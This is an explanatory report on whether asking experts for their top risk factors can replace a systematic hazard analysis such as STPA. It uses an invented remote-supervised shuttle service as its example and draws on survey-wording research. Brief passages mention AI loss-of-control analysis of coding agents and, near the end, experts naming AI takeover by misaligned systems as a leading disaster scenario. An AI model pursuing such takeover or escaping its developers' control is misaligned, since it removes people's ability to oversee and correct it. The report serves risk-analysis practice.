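# Asking experts for their main safety risk factors instead of running a systematic hazard analysis

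## What a hazard analysis does and what the interview replaces

A hazard analysis is a search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before anything has gone wrong. Engineers do such analyses for aircraft, chemical plants and automated vehicles, and researchers have recently begun to do them for advanced AI. The thorough kinds follow a written procedure and take a lot of expert time. A safety team that can't spare that time can instead ask several experts for the three to five risk factors they think matter most, and build risk scenarios from the answers. This section first describes what the full analysis does, because that determines what the team gives up by skipping it.

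### Losses, hazards, risk factors and risk scenarios

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system refuse to accept, such as a death or the theft of data. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with a nuclear power plant. The hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether it kills anyone also depends on the wind and how close the nearest town is. The plant's engineers can't control the wind and perhaps have little control over the town, but they have some control over the release, so they try to prevent it.

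A risk factor is any condition that an expert says makes a loss more likely or worse. It may be a cause, a hazard or a background circumstance, and the expert needn't say which. A risk scenario describes the sequence of events that leads from starting conditions to a loss, in enough detail that people can test it or guard against it.

Interviews produce risk factors, which need more work before a team can use them. For example, Leveson and Thomas list "the operator is distracted" among the phrases that people wrongly write down as hazards. It describes only one component of the system, and a distracted operator may not endanger anyone if the vehicles they control are all parked. The hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a vehicle being too close to a person to stop in time. An attentive operator can also cause that state, and a team that starts from the distraction may never look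 at how.

The other gap is that a risk factor isn't a scenario. "Delayed video" is a good risk factor, but it leaves out who is watching the video, what they do based on it, and why nothing else prevents the harm. Leveson and Thomas call listing single factors the most common mistake in scenario writing, because it makes it easy to miss how several factors combine.

### An invented shuttle service

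In this report's invented running example, a town operates six automated shuttles on a fixed route with no staff on board. One remote operator supervises all six from a control room. When a shuttle encounters something its driving software can't resolve, it stops and alerts the operator, who checks its camera video and sends the command "proceed" if the way is clear. The town's safety team could interview twelve experts. It could also carry out a systematic hazard analysis, a search that follows a model of the system step by step so that others can check what the team examined.

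The systematic method here is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it around the idea that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed.

The standard illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, goes through the descent event by event. The legs deployed as planned. The sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which was within the design specification, and sent a brief signal to the computer, as the design required. The computer took the signal for a touchdown and shut down the engines, as specified. The lander was still in the air, and it hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. The software lacked a requirement that would have kept the engines running, and according to Thomas the safety assessment had overlooked the omission because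 it relied on methods that look for failures. (Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so this is an advocate's example, though a fair one.)

Other methods have different starting points. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a system in turn could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process section by section, using guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" to look for dangerous departures from what the designers intended. A hazard identification workshop (HAZID) is a structured brainstorm, typically held early in a project, in which a team goes through a checklist of hazard types and decides which apply.

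In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI developer could lose control of the coding agents it uses internally. They rejected FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual components, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined process sections with a clear design intent. They used STPA and two other methods designed to analyse interactions.

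### The four steps of STPA, for one command

The first step is to state the losses and the hazards. The shuttle team picks two losses: death or injury of anyone in or near a shuttle (L-1), and damage to a shuttle or to other property (L-2). Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2021), in *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles*, used nearly the same pair when they applied STPA to a car that a person steers from a control centre over the mobile network. The team then writes down the system states that could lead to these losses. Two are enough here:

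- H-1: A shuttle does not keep a safe distance from people and objects.
- H-2: A shuttle stands still on the tram line that crosses its route.

Neither hazard includes a cause. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping components such as brakes and engines out of this list, because naming one so early makes it easy to overlook less obvious causes. They also suggest grouping the hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

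In the second step the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The operator is at the top, followed by each shuttle's driving software, then the motor, brakes and steering. The operator sends "Proceed" down to the driving software and receives the video and the shuttle's speed, position and requests for help. A fuller diagram would put the company's managers above the operator, since they decide how many shuttles one person watches. Drawing the diagram can already expose a flaw. This one includes no feedback to the operator about how old the picture on the screen is.

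The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard because the controller omits it, gives it when it shouldn't, times it badly or applies it for the wrong duration. The team takes each command in the diagram and tries all four possibilities. For "proceed" the result might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
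|---|---|---|
| Missing | The operator does not send "proceed" while a shuttle is standing on the tram line and the way ahead is clear | H-2 |
| Given when it should not be | The operator sends "proceed" while a person is in the shuttle's path | H-1 |
| Badly timed | The operator sends "proceed" too late, when a gap in oncoming traffic is already closing | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable: "proceed" is a single signal, and nobody holds it down | None |

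The table correctly omits delayed video. Leveson and Thomas insist that an unsafe control action should state the true situation and leave out what the controller believes about it. For example, "The operator sends 'proceed' while a person is in the path" is acceptable, but "The operator sends 'proceed' in the mistaken belief that the path is clear" is not, because it already includes one explanation when there may be others.

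In the fourth step, the team looks for explanations by writing loss scenarios, STPA's name for its risk scenarios. For the second row of the table, the team asks why an operator would do what that row describes. Thomas separates cases where the feedback showed the situation correctly and the operator still decided wrongly from cases where the feedback didn't show the situation, as with old video.

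The age of the video depends a good deal on the equipment. In a driving simulator, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, measured a mean delay of about 0.41 seconds from camera to screen before they added any network delay, and roughly 0.5 to 0.7 seconds afterwards. They also cite a setup on a 4G network that had a delay of 0.15 to 0.2 seconds. If the delay for the shuttles is 0.6 seconds, one scenario would run as follows.

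A shuttle stops at a bus stop because a sheet of plastic film is lying across its lane. The software can't identify the object, so it requests help from an operator. The operator sees only the film in the lane and takes one second to decide and press "proceed". When the command goes out, the image the operator relied on is 1.6 seconds old. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second has moved more than two metres, from the pavement to the middle of the lane, and is now standing in the flagged patch of road. The software is designed to ignore anything in that patch for the next three seconds, because otherwise it would stop for the same plastic again, so the shuttle moves off and hits the person.

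Nothing has failed in this scenario, since the cameras, network and software all met their specifications and the operator followed the procedure. The scenario is also specific enough to act on. The team could have the shuttle reject any "proceed" if the flagged patch has changed since the frame the operator was looking at, and test that rule on a closed track with a dummy.

In a second kind of scenario, a correct command goes wrong on the way. The operator sends "proceed" while the lane is empty, the network delays the signal for four seconds, and the shuttle starts when the lane is no longer empty. The team has to look for these scenarios separately, because the operator made no mistake and so the table of unsafe control actions can't lead to them.

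Something close to the table's second row happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The notice gives no reason for the wrong answer, so STPA's third step is done for this incident and the fourth is still open.

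A full analysis repeats all this for every command. Hoffmann and Diermeyer found 17 unsafe control actions for the brake command alone, and 27 possible causes for just one of them, the operator failing to brake for an object ahead. Video delay on the network wasn't among the 27. They found it when they reached a different entry, the operator braking too late, and had to ask what could make a driver late. STPA is meant to find causes by working through each entry this way, which also makes it slow. Participants in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) needed more time for it than for FMEA or for fault trees, another older method.

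### What the interview does instead

In the interview, the team asks each expert a capped question, which is an open question with a limit on the number of answers, here three to five risk factors. This replaces the diagram and the table. Twelve experts will give between 36 and 60 answers. The team merges answers that mean the same thing, such as "laggy cameras" and "video delay", and then writes risk scenarios from the merged list by working out who does what, and when, in the events leading to a loss.

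In STPA the team searches a model of the system, while in the interview it relies on what the experts remember. For the shuttles, the two methods could easily find different hazards. Several of the twelve might name delayed video, since anyone who has driven a vehicle remotely has experienced it. It is much less certain that one of them would connect it with the three seconds during which the software ignores the flagged patch, because that person would have to know both facts and put them together during the interview. It is even less certain that one would mention the "proceed" that never comes while a shuttle stands on the tram line, because they would have to think, unprompted, of something that fails to happen. The table has a row for this case, so a reviewer could see if the team had left it blank. With only a merged list of factors, nobody can tell whether the experts considered the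 tram line and thought it minor, or never thought of it.

STPA also relies on experts' memories, so its contrast with interviews is less sharp than it may seem. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study of STPA with ChatGPT, treats expert knowledge as essential at every step of its analysis. Thomas's simplest advice for finding the causes behind a scenario is to ask the people who know the system. On one real project, their answers took under 15 minutes, and one was that the feedback was out of date because of a delay. In an STPA session, an expert is asked something like why the video doesn't show a person who is in the path. That scenario comes from the STPA model, whereas an expert in an interview has to think of both the scenario and its cause.

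The model also depends on who builds it. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and identify different hazards. In their view, the method makes these judgements open to audit but doesn't remove them. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close together two components are or how a fire would spread. The six shuttles charge side by side in a depot overnight. A battery fire could spread from one to the next without any command from the operator, so an analyst working down the list of commands could miss it. An expert who has run a bus depot might well mention it first.

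## Deciding whether interviews are good enough

Interviews and STPA can both miss things, so a team has to choose between them on other grounds, mainly how much effort the analysis would take and what the result is for. Nobody appears to have published a test of a capped question against STPA on the same system. The only evidence is indirect, from engineers who carried out an STPA and reported the effort, and from practitioners who said whether they could imagine using one.

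### What a systematic analysis costs

Few published analyses report how long the work took, but *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014) does. Two of the four researchers analysed a car system that warns the driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't react. They spent one week finding the unsafe commands and two more finding the causes, alongside other work throughout. Neither had more than five years' experience in the field. They found 14 unsafe commands or events and 22 hazards, though they use "hazard" loosely, for faults such as a wrongly calculated brake pressure.

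Three weeks sounds manageable, but it doesn't include drawing the control structure. The researchers started from an existing detailed diagram, and they warn that the quality of the results depends directly on it. They also stopped before turning the causes into safety requirements. The shuttle team has no such diagram, and to draw one it would need documents from the shuttle manufacturer, the supplier of the operator's console, and the mobile network provider, any of which may refuse to share them.

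*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that AI developers should try STPA, and cites a larger pilot at Google. Two engineers there worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services, which is five person-months if part-time meant half-time. According to the pilot's own write-up, finding the same defects up front would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the write-up was co-written by Thomas, who also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and it is easier to say what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

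Someone also has to learn the method, which Mylius estimates takes a few weeks of training or self-study for a person who already works in system safety. A town's transport office may not employ such a person. In *Risk and Safety Management of Autonomous Systems*, a master's thesis on autonomous ships, Manzur Tirado, Brown and Valdez Banda (2020) call STPA very resource-intensive because it takes so much of experts' time, but they still recommend it as the most comprehensive of the methods they reviewed.

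Reading the output of a systematic analysis also takes time. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a driverless car. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", covers dangers that arise without any breakdown.) They considered only one hazard, the car coming too close to a pedestrian, and two ways it could happen. The car might fail to stop for a person in its lane, or it might steer out of its lane towards a person nearby. From these they derived 14 unsafe control actions and kept 12. The 12 led to 103 loss scenarios, more than eight each, because in STPA the analyst considers different types of cause separately, such as a bad sensor reading, a flawed algorithm or a broken controller. At 15 minutes per scenario, a team would need about 26 hours to discuss all the scenarios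 for this one hazard.

Graubohm and colleagues dropped two unsafe control actions that concerned mistakes by a remote driver, which they thought needed a separate analysis. In the shuttle service, a remote operator makes the most important decisions, so the shuttle's team couldn't treat 103 as an upper limit.

However, much of this output overlaps. The researchers cut the list to 55 scenarios, mainly by removing hardware and communications failures, which a different standard covers. They then looked for outside circumstances that could trigger the remaining scenarios, such as a low sun that blinds the sensors, and limited themselves to 18. Some of these applied to more than 40 scenarios each. This favours interviews, because an expert who names one such circumstance in a couple of words may have identified a cause of dozens of scenarios, even if the expert can't explain every way it leads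 to a collision.

The volume also depends on how widely a team defines a loss. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a modified STPA on a simple web application that recommends hiking trails. They counted things like poor personalisation and high maintenance costs as losses, and listed 145 losses for 20 kinds of stakeholder. From those they identified 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, helped them work through all the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. Language models have improved a lot since, so writing out the entries should now cost very little. Someone still has to decide which entries matter, and Hong and colleagues explored safeguards for only three of the 50 merged hazards.

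### What interviews offer in return

Interviews take less work than a systematic hazard analysis, but twelve one-hour conversations with a single interviewer still take 24 person-hours, and the team then has to merge the answers and write the scenarios. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that collecting expert judgement takes a lot of time and is prone to mental biases, so it typically needs an experienced facilitator. They are mainly discussing a harder task, estimating the numbers for a quantitative model of AI risk. Naming three to five factors is easier, but the warning about bias still applies.

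The time saved matters most when a decision has to be made soon. If the town has to sign the contract for the operator's console in three weeks, a list of factors from interviews can still change the contract, while a five-month analysis would finish too late.

An interview also doesn't need a finished design. Before the town has chosen a supplier, nobody can draw a diagram of the operator's commands, but a person who has run a remote-control room elsewhere can already warn that operators lose track when two vehicles call at once. An STPA can start early too, which Mylius counts among its advantages because the results can then shape the design. But if Sulaman and colleagues are right about how much the results depend on the diagram, a rough early diagram will give rough results.

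Interviews can also reveal practices that no document records. The shuttle service's written procedure requires the operator to check the video before every "proceed". In an interview, an operator might admit to pressing it as soon as the request appears on busy mornings, because the obstacle is usually a pigeon. An analyst who worked only from the documents would model a check that the operator sometimes skips. A good STPA team would talk to the operators too, so this is an advantage over relying on documents more than over STPA.

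The experts also do some of the prioritizing. STPA can't supply accident probabilities, as Manzur Tirado and colleagues point out, so a team with 103 scenarios still has to decide where to begin. Limiting how many factors each expert can name makes them leave out those that seem less important. But experts can only choose among the factors that come to mind. And if ten of the twelve name video delay, the team knows that ten people thought of it, but not how likely it is to kill someone.

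IEC 31010 is the international standard on risk assessment techniques. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), a national edition identical to the 2019 international text, lists interviews among techniques for eliciting views from stakeholders and experts. That group also includes brainstorming, surveys and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Checklists, FMEA and HAZOP are in the next group, which covers techniques for identifying risk. STPA has no entry of its own. In this arrangement, interviews are a source of material for the other techniques.

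In an interview, unlike in a brainstorming session, an expert has time to think and needn't defer to a senior colleague. But no colleagues are there to jog the expert's memory, for example by mentioning a tram line, or to object when the expert is wrong.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management standards for AI systems also recommend interviews with internal and external experts as one way to find out what could happen, along with incident reports on similar systems and usability studies. A team that interviews experts is therefore following accepted practice, but that would be harder to claim if the team did nothing else.

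### Is STPA too slow for AI development?

Mylius considers the more general objection that methods like STPA involve too much process, slow down developers who work under pressure, and may distract from the most significant risks. He replies that a team needn't analyse everything. It can pick the one loss it cares about most, go through every command in the control structure, and write scenarios only for the ones that could lead to that loss. He adds that the effort should be proportionate to the harm at stake, and that a developer can reuse parts of one analysis for the next product.

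The reply is only partly convincing. Mylius accepts that the team still needs a detailed control structure, so it can only reduce its work from the third step onward. The size of that reduction depends on the system. Limiting the analysis to death and injury, and dropping property damage, would spare the shuttle team almost no work, because a shuttle standing on a tram line can kill people as well as wreck a tram. Both hazards would stay in the analysis, and so would every row of the table for "proceed". Graubohm and colleagues identified 103 scenarios even though they considered only one loss and one hazard. Still, the reply shows that a team can choose how much STPA to do, and could even do a small analysis alongside its interviews. A team that says it lacks the resources for STPA should therefore also say how much of the method it considered using.

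For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose jobs involved assessing machine-learning systems for social and ethical risks. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and another five introducing STPA, using a new surgical technique. The participants then discussed each method for about ten minutes.

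They liked the structure that both methods offered. Their doubts were mostly about their employers. One product manager thought the methods were so far from the company's engineering culture that it would have to hire an entirely new type of person. Others explained that product teams are rewarded for launching, so any extra step before a launch is unwelcome. Many already knew something like FMEA but not STPA, and they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they explored it. They also wondered how either method would work for a system with no defined use, such as a large language model.

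A research scientist in the study found it very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of the entire system. If that is typical, an STPA could stall at the second step, which requires such a model, before the search for unsafe commands begins. The difficulty could also be a reason to attempt that step, since a company would learn something worrying if it couldn't model its own system.

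These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and only two of the 30 worked as engineers. The interviews also left too little time for useful comments on loss scenarios, the step that produced 103 entries for one hazard in the German study. Rismani and colleagues therefore provide decent evidence that companies would resist STPA, but very little about whether it would be worth the effort.

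The large AI developers seem to have relied mostly on experts, at least until 2025. Mylius looked at 2024 and 2025 versions of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which set out how these companies will manage severe risks. The companies mentioned workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. A company may do more than it publishes, so this is better evidence of what outsiders could check than of what the companies did internally.

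Ziosi and colleagues, again looking mostly at 2025 versions of the frameworks, found that many companies concentrated on what a model can do, such as helping to make weapons, and on how it tends to behave. The companies paid less systematic attention to the setting in which people use the model and what it can reach from there. One would expect this gap if workshop participants mostly study models, though Ziosi and colleagues don't attribute it to this.

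Regulation doesn't settle what is good enough either. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for risk modelling, but doesn't define the phrase. Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there was still no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### Five questions for making the choice

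A team can decide whether interviews are good enough by answering five questions. The questions are a matter of judgement, and no study has validated them as a set.

| Question | Interviews are more likely to be enough if | A systematic analysis is more likely to be worth its cost if |
|---|---|---|
| What will the team use the result for? | It wants ideas for tests | It wants to support a claim that the system is safe |
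| How severe is the worst loss? | People can repair it or pay for it | Someone could die, or nobody could reverse the harm |
| How new is the system? | The experts have worked with several like it | Hardly anyone has run one for long |
| How tightly do its parts interact? | Trouble in one part spreads slowly enough for someone to notice | Normal behaviour in one part can cause danger in another within seconds |
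| Does a design document exist? | There is none yet, or the supplier won't share it | The team has one, and it matches the system in use |

The intended use matters most. Suppose the shuttle team wants ideas for trials on a closed track. Each factor on its list leads to a test, and a good test is worth running even if the list is incomplete. If "delayed video" is on the list, the team will delay the video and drive at a dummy. It may then discover the three seconds when the software ignores the flagged patch, although no expert mentioned them. If nobody names a factor, the team won't test for it, but it can add the test later if someone thinks of it. Interviews are therefore good enough for this purpose, almost regardless of the other answers.

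Now suppose the team wants to tell the town council that the service is safe enough to open. Whether it is safe enough depends largely on the factors that nobody named, and the list contains no information about those. Mylius even says that high assurance is impossible without a systematic method, because the developer can't be certain that they haven't missed anything significant.

Graubohm and colleagues found STPA systematic, and useful for checking and extending what experts had already produced. But they stress that it contributes little to finding the hazards in the first place, since the analyst has to write these down at the start. An analyst who forgets a dangerous behaviour at that point won't write the scenarios that follow from it. They also leave open whether anyone can adequately verify how thorough an STPA has been. So a completed STPA doesn't prove that a system is safe. It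 does leave a record that others can check, which matters because IEC 31010 calls for independent review of a risk analysis, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

Severity is mostly a question of proportion, as in Mylius's reply. Novelty is harder to deal with because it weakens both methods. Experts have less to remember about a new kind of system, and Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. An STPA of a new system also lacks a settled list of hazards to start from. For a very new system, interviews may be most useful for supplying that list.

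Tight interaction is a clearer reason not to rely on interviews, because one expert would have to know both halves of a combination such as the old video and the ignored patch, and different suppliers may have designed them. A missing design document makes an STPA harder but doesn't make the interviews any better, so it is a better reason to postpone the STPA than to drop it.

For the shuttles, three of the answers are reasons to use STPA: people could die, few towns have run such a service, and its parts affect each other within seconds. The town doesn't have the design documents yet, so it would be sensible to interview the twelve experts now, use their answers to plan the track trials, and use the contract to require the supplier to hand over the documents. The team can then carry out the STPA before the first passenger boards.

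Until then, the list should include a note on how it was made. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register, the document in which a team keeps its identified risks, also record how the team identified them and what assumptions it made in doing so. Without such a note, someone preparing the council's papers a year later could mistake the list of merged factors for the result of a full analysis.

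## Choosing the experts and wording the question

The shuttle team has decided to interview twelve experts before it attempts an STPA. It now has to choose the experts and word the question, and small differences in either can change which risk factors it lists.

### Whom to ask

People mostly know about the dangers they work close to. The table below gives one way to divide the twelve interviews. It is based on common sense, because nobody seems to have tested which dangers the designers, operators and maintainers of one system would each name.

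| Who | Interviews | Well placed to see | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers of the driving software and the operator's console | 2 | Built-in limits, such as the three seconds in which the software ignores the flagged patch | What people do with the system on a busy day |
| Remote operators from similar services | 3 | Shortcuts, and what happens when two vehicles call at once | Why the software behaves as it does |
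| Maintainers | 2 | Dirt, wear, and parts that work in the workshop but not in the rain | Problems that leave no trace on the vehicle |
| A manager | 1 | Staffing, budgets and pressure to run on time | Whatever the staff don't report |
| Incident investigators | 2 | How several small problems combined in past accidents | Dangers that haven't caused an accident yet |
| People exposed to the harm | 2 | How people really behave around the vehicles | How the technology works |

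The two exposed people could be a tram driver who crosses the route every day and a trainer who teaches blind residents to get around the town. Neither knows much about automated vehicles. But the trainer knows that blind pedestrians listen for engines, and a panel of engineers might never think of the danger this creates when an electric shuttle pulls away from a stop almost silently.

Large panels can have this gap too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts judged that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to nearly all of them. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a panel of risk practitioners from large companies, staff of national AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. These experts may well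 be right about who is vulnerable, but they can't know everything that users and the public would have named.

The twelve should also be independent. Three operators from the same control room will have picked up the same habits and heard the same stories, so it would be better to recruit them from three different control rooms. The team should promise everyone that their name won't appear next to their answers, because an operator won't admit to pressing "proceed" without looking at the video if the manager will see who said it.

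Some of the experts a team invites will decline, which can skew the result. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI* reports on 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024. The interviewer looked for a mix of opinions, backgrounds and seniority, but also for people who were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential AI safety organisation, was available. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, whose own view is largely missing. One reader complained that the panel leaned towards AI companies and people close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder, whom the reader considered more optimistic than most. Another doubted that a "representative sample" of such a field means anything, and a third pointed out that the interviewer had disclosed the problem.

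The shuttle team, too, can do little more than disclose who is missing. If the software supplier won't let its designers talk, the team may lose the only people who know about the three-second window, and it should record that in its notes. Whether twelve people are enough depends on how many new factors the last few interviews still produce.

### What "most important" means

Suppose one of the operators has six risk factors in mind. The estimates here are invented, like the shuttles.

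| Risk factor | How often it would cause harm | Likely harm | What prevention would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking for harmless objects | 10 times a year | A standing passenger gets a bruise | A year of work on the driving software |
| Misjudging the kerb at stops | 4 times a year | A damaged wheel | New sensors on all six shuttles |
| Dirty cameras | Once a year | A scraped parked car | Wiping the lenses every morning |
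| Delayed video | Once in 10 years | A pedestrian dies | A small software change |
| Stopping on the tram line | Once in 50 years | Five tram passengers die | A new signalling link with the tram company |
| Charging side by side | Once in 100 years | All six shuttles burn in an empty depot | Parking them farther apart |

If the team asks for the three most important factors, the operator could reasonably give any of three answers. An operator who thinks of likelihood will name hard braking, the kerb and dirty cameras. One who thinks of severity will name the tram line, delayed video and the charging arrangement, none of which is on the first list. One who thinks of what the town could easily prevent will name dirty cameras, the charging arrangement and delayed video.

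Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises weighing likelihood and severity together. That is sensible, but it doesn't make a vague question clear. In the table, delayed video and the tram line would each cause an average of one death every ten years, so an expert who multiplied likelihood by severity would rank them equally. Few experts will do that calculation in an interview, and the team won't know which ones did.

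In the 2026 study, experts on AI risk ranked the risks differently when the researchers changed the question. When the experts assumed that nobody would add any safeguards, competition between AI developers was one of the five most severe risks. They gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, by 2030. When they assumed pragmatic, affordable safeguards, their estimate fell to 7%. That put competition below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), neither of which had been in the top five.

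The researchers also asked each expert which three risks concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th by severity. The different question may explain only part of this gap, because the experts had rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their three concerns from all 24.

Opinion polls provide cleaner evidence because pollsters can assign wordings at random. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) gave each of about 900 American adults one of four versions of a question about the most important problem. The traditional version was about the problem "facing the country today", and 49% mentioned the economy or unemployment first, while 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. The figures were 32% and 7% when the question was about the world instead of the country, and 21% and 14% when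 it was about the world in the future. The last version also replaced "important" with "serious" and added "if nothing is done to stop it", and the figures were 10% and 25%.

The scope, the period and the assumption about prevention had a much larger effect than the switch from "important" to "serious". When Yeager and colleagues changed only that word in the traditional question, in a later online experiment, the economy went from 51% to 46% and the environment stayed at 1%. The respondents were members of the public giving their first thought, and experts who give three to five answers may shift less. The last few words of the question are still relevant to a safety team. Yeager and colleagues added them because people may leave out a serious problem if they expect someone to solve it. A tram driver, for example, might not mention a dangerous crossing because they assume the town will install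 a signal there.

So the shuttle team should write down what it means. One possible wording is:

> Suppose the six shuttles run for five years with only the safeguards on this page. Which three to five conditions would be most likely to contribute to a death or a serious injury?

This wording sets a severity threshold and lets the experts rank whatever exceeds it by likelihood. It also fixes the period and prevents the experts from assuming safeguards that nobody has promised. The page has to list the promised safeguards, because otherwise each expert will imagine a different set. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic mitigations" short and accept that their experts may have pictured different policies.

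This wording excludes the fire in the empty depot, although the team has decided that damage to property is a loss. It also gives a tram crash that kills five the same weight as an accident that kills one. If the team cares about property damage, the number of deaths per accident or ease of prevention, it should ask about each separately, because combining them in one question would bring back the original confusion.

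### What the limit gains and loses

Without a limit on the number of factors, some experts would give three answers and others thirty. Suppose eleven of the twelve experts name four factors each and the other, a designer, names 25. The designer supplies 36% of all the answers, so the merged list will lean heavily toward one person's worries. With a limit of five, the designer's share falls to 10%. The limit also makes each expert choose which factors matter most, so the team learns something about priorities without a separate rating exercise. The team also has fewer answers to merge.

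Asking each expert for only five factors leaves out any they would have ranked sixth or lower. If all twelve experts ranked frost on the cameras sixth, it would appear on nobody's list, while a factor that one expert ranked third and the other eleven thought was silly would appear. The team would have no sign that it had missed a factor on which everyone agreed.

There is little evidence about the effect of limiting how many factors each expert can name. In their polls, Yeager and colleagues found nearly identical results whether they counted only the first problem each person mentioned or all of them. A low limit therefore needn't distort the ranking of common answers. But the shuttle team also wants factors that only one person would think of, and percentages for the most popular topics can't show how many of those a limit removes.

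A limit on the number of answers can also encourage people to reach it. *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India* cites a German experiment by Meitinger and Kunz, in which people wrote more concisely and covered more themes when the web page had five small answer boxes. Likewise, an expert who would have stopped after two factors may look for a third if the interviewer asks for at least three. Some of these extra answers will be padding, so the interviewer should accept two factors from an expert who has no more.

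The team can avoid much of the loss by continuing to ask after the fifth answer. Interviewers for the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, follow open questions about candidates and parties with "anything else?" until the person says no (Chang, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021, *Ambivalence About International Trade in Open- and Closed-ended Survey Responses*). For the shuttles, this might add five minutes to each interview. The team should record later answers, such as frost on the cameras, separately from the first three to five so that it can still compare the experts' priorities fairly.

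### An open question or a fixed list

The team could give the experts a list of risk factors to choose from instead of asking them to name their own. Answers from a list are much easier to count, but a list can change people's answers a great deal, as the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott found in a 1987 survey experiment.

Interviewers asked one random group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Only about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Interviewers read these four problems to a second group and added that people could name a different one if they preferred. In that group, 60% chose one of the four. A reader who saw only the second result would have thought these problems dominated Americans' worries.

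Krosnick's (1999) review, *Survey Research*, concludes that people tend to pick from the choices offered even when the best answer isn't among them. An "other" line at the bottom of a list therefore does little to catch risk factors the list omits. The people who do use it may also be more worried than the rest. *What else are you worried about?* describes a survey that followed a fixed list of worries with an open question. Each extra point on a person's average worry score for the list doubled the odds that they would answer the open question. An expert who worries little overall but has one unusual and important concern might therefore leave the line blank.

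Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, conclude more mildly from these experiments and similar work that open and closed questions sometimes gave different results but both produced reasonable and informative data. Schuman and Scott had also deliberately listed four problems that people rarely mentioned, and a list that included the obvious candidates would have distorted the answers less. In *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* (2012), Schuman warned against both taking survey percentages literally and dismissing them, and welcomed having two versions of a question because we learn something different from each.

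The shuttle team would have trouble writing a good list, though, because it doesn't yet know which answers are obvious. Survey professionals have missed obvious candidates too. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes a 1979 experiment in which Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One version offered five choices, such as high income and chances for advancement. In the open version, nearly 60% of the answers fell outside those five.

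Open questions have the opposite weakness. Schuman and Presser also asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only 4.6% gave that answer unprompted. Perhaps many people thought it was too obvious to mention. An expert might think the same about keeping shuttles off tram lines, so the team shouldn't assume that experts consider an unmentioned danger minor.

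Two studies of AI risk used the two formats and produced different findings. One consisted of 17 open interviews with AI safety experts, because the interviewer believed that many of the field's ideas had been discussed but never written down. The most common disaster scenario was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. Some experts objected to the assumptions behind that scenario, and some worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. They also listed mistakes they thought their field had made, such as being too insular. A list of risks to rate would have given them little room to object to the list itself.

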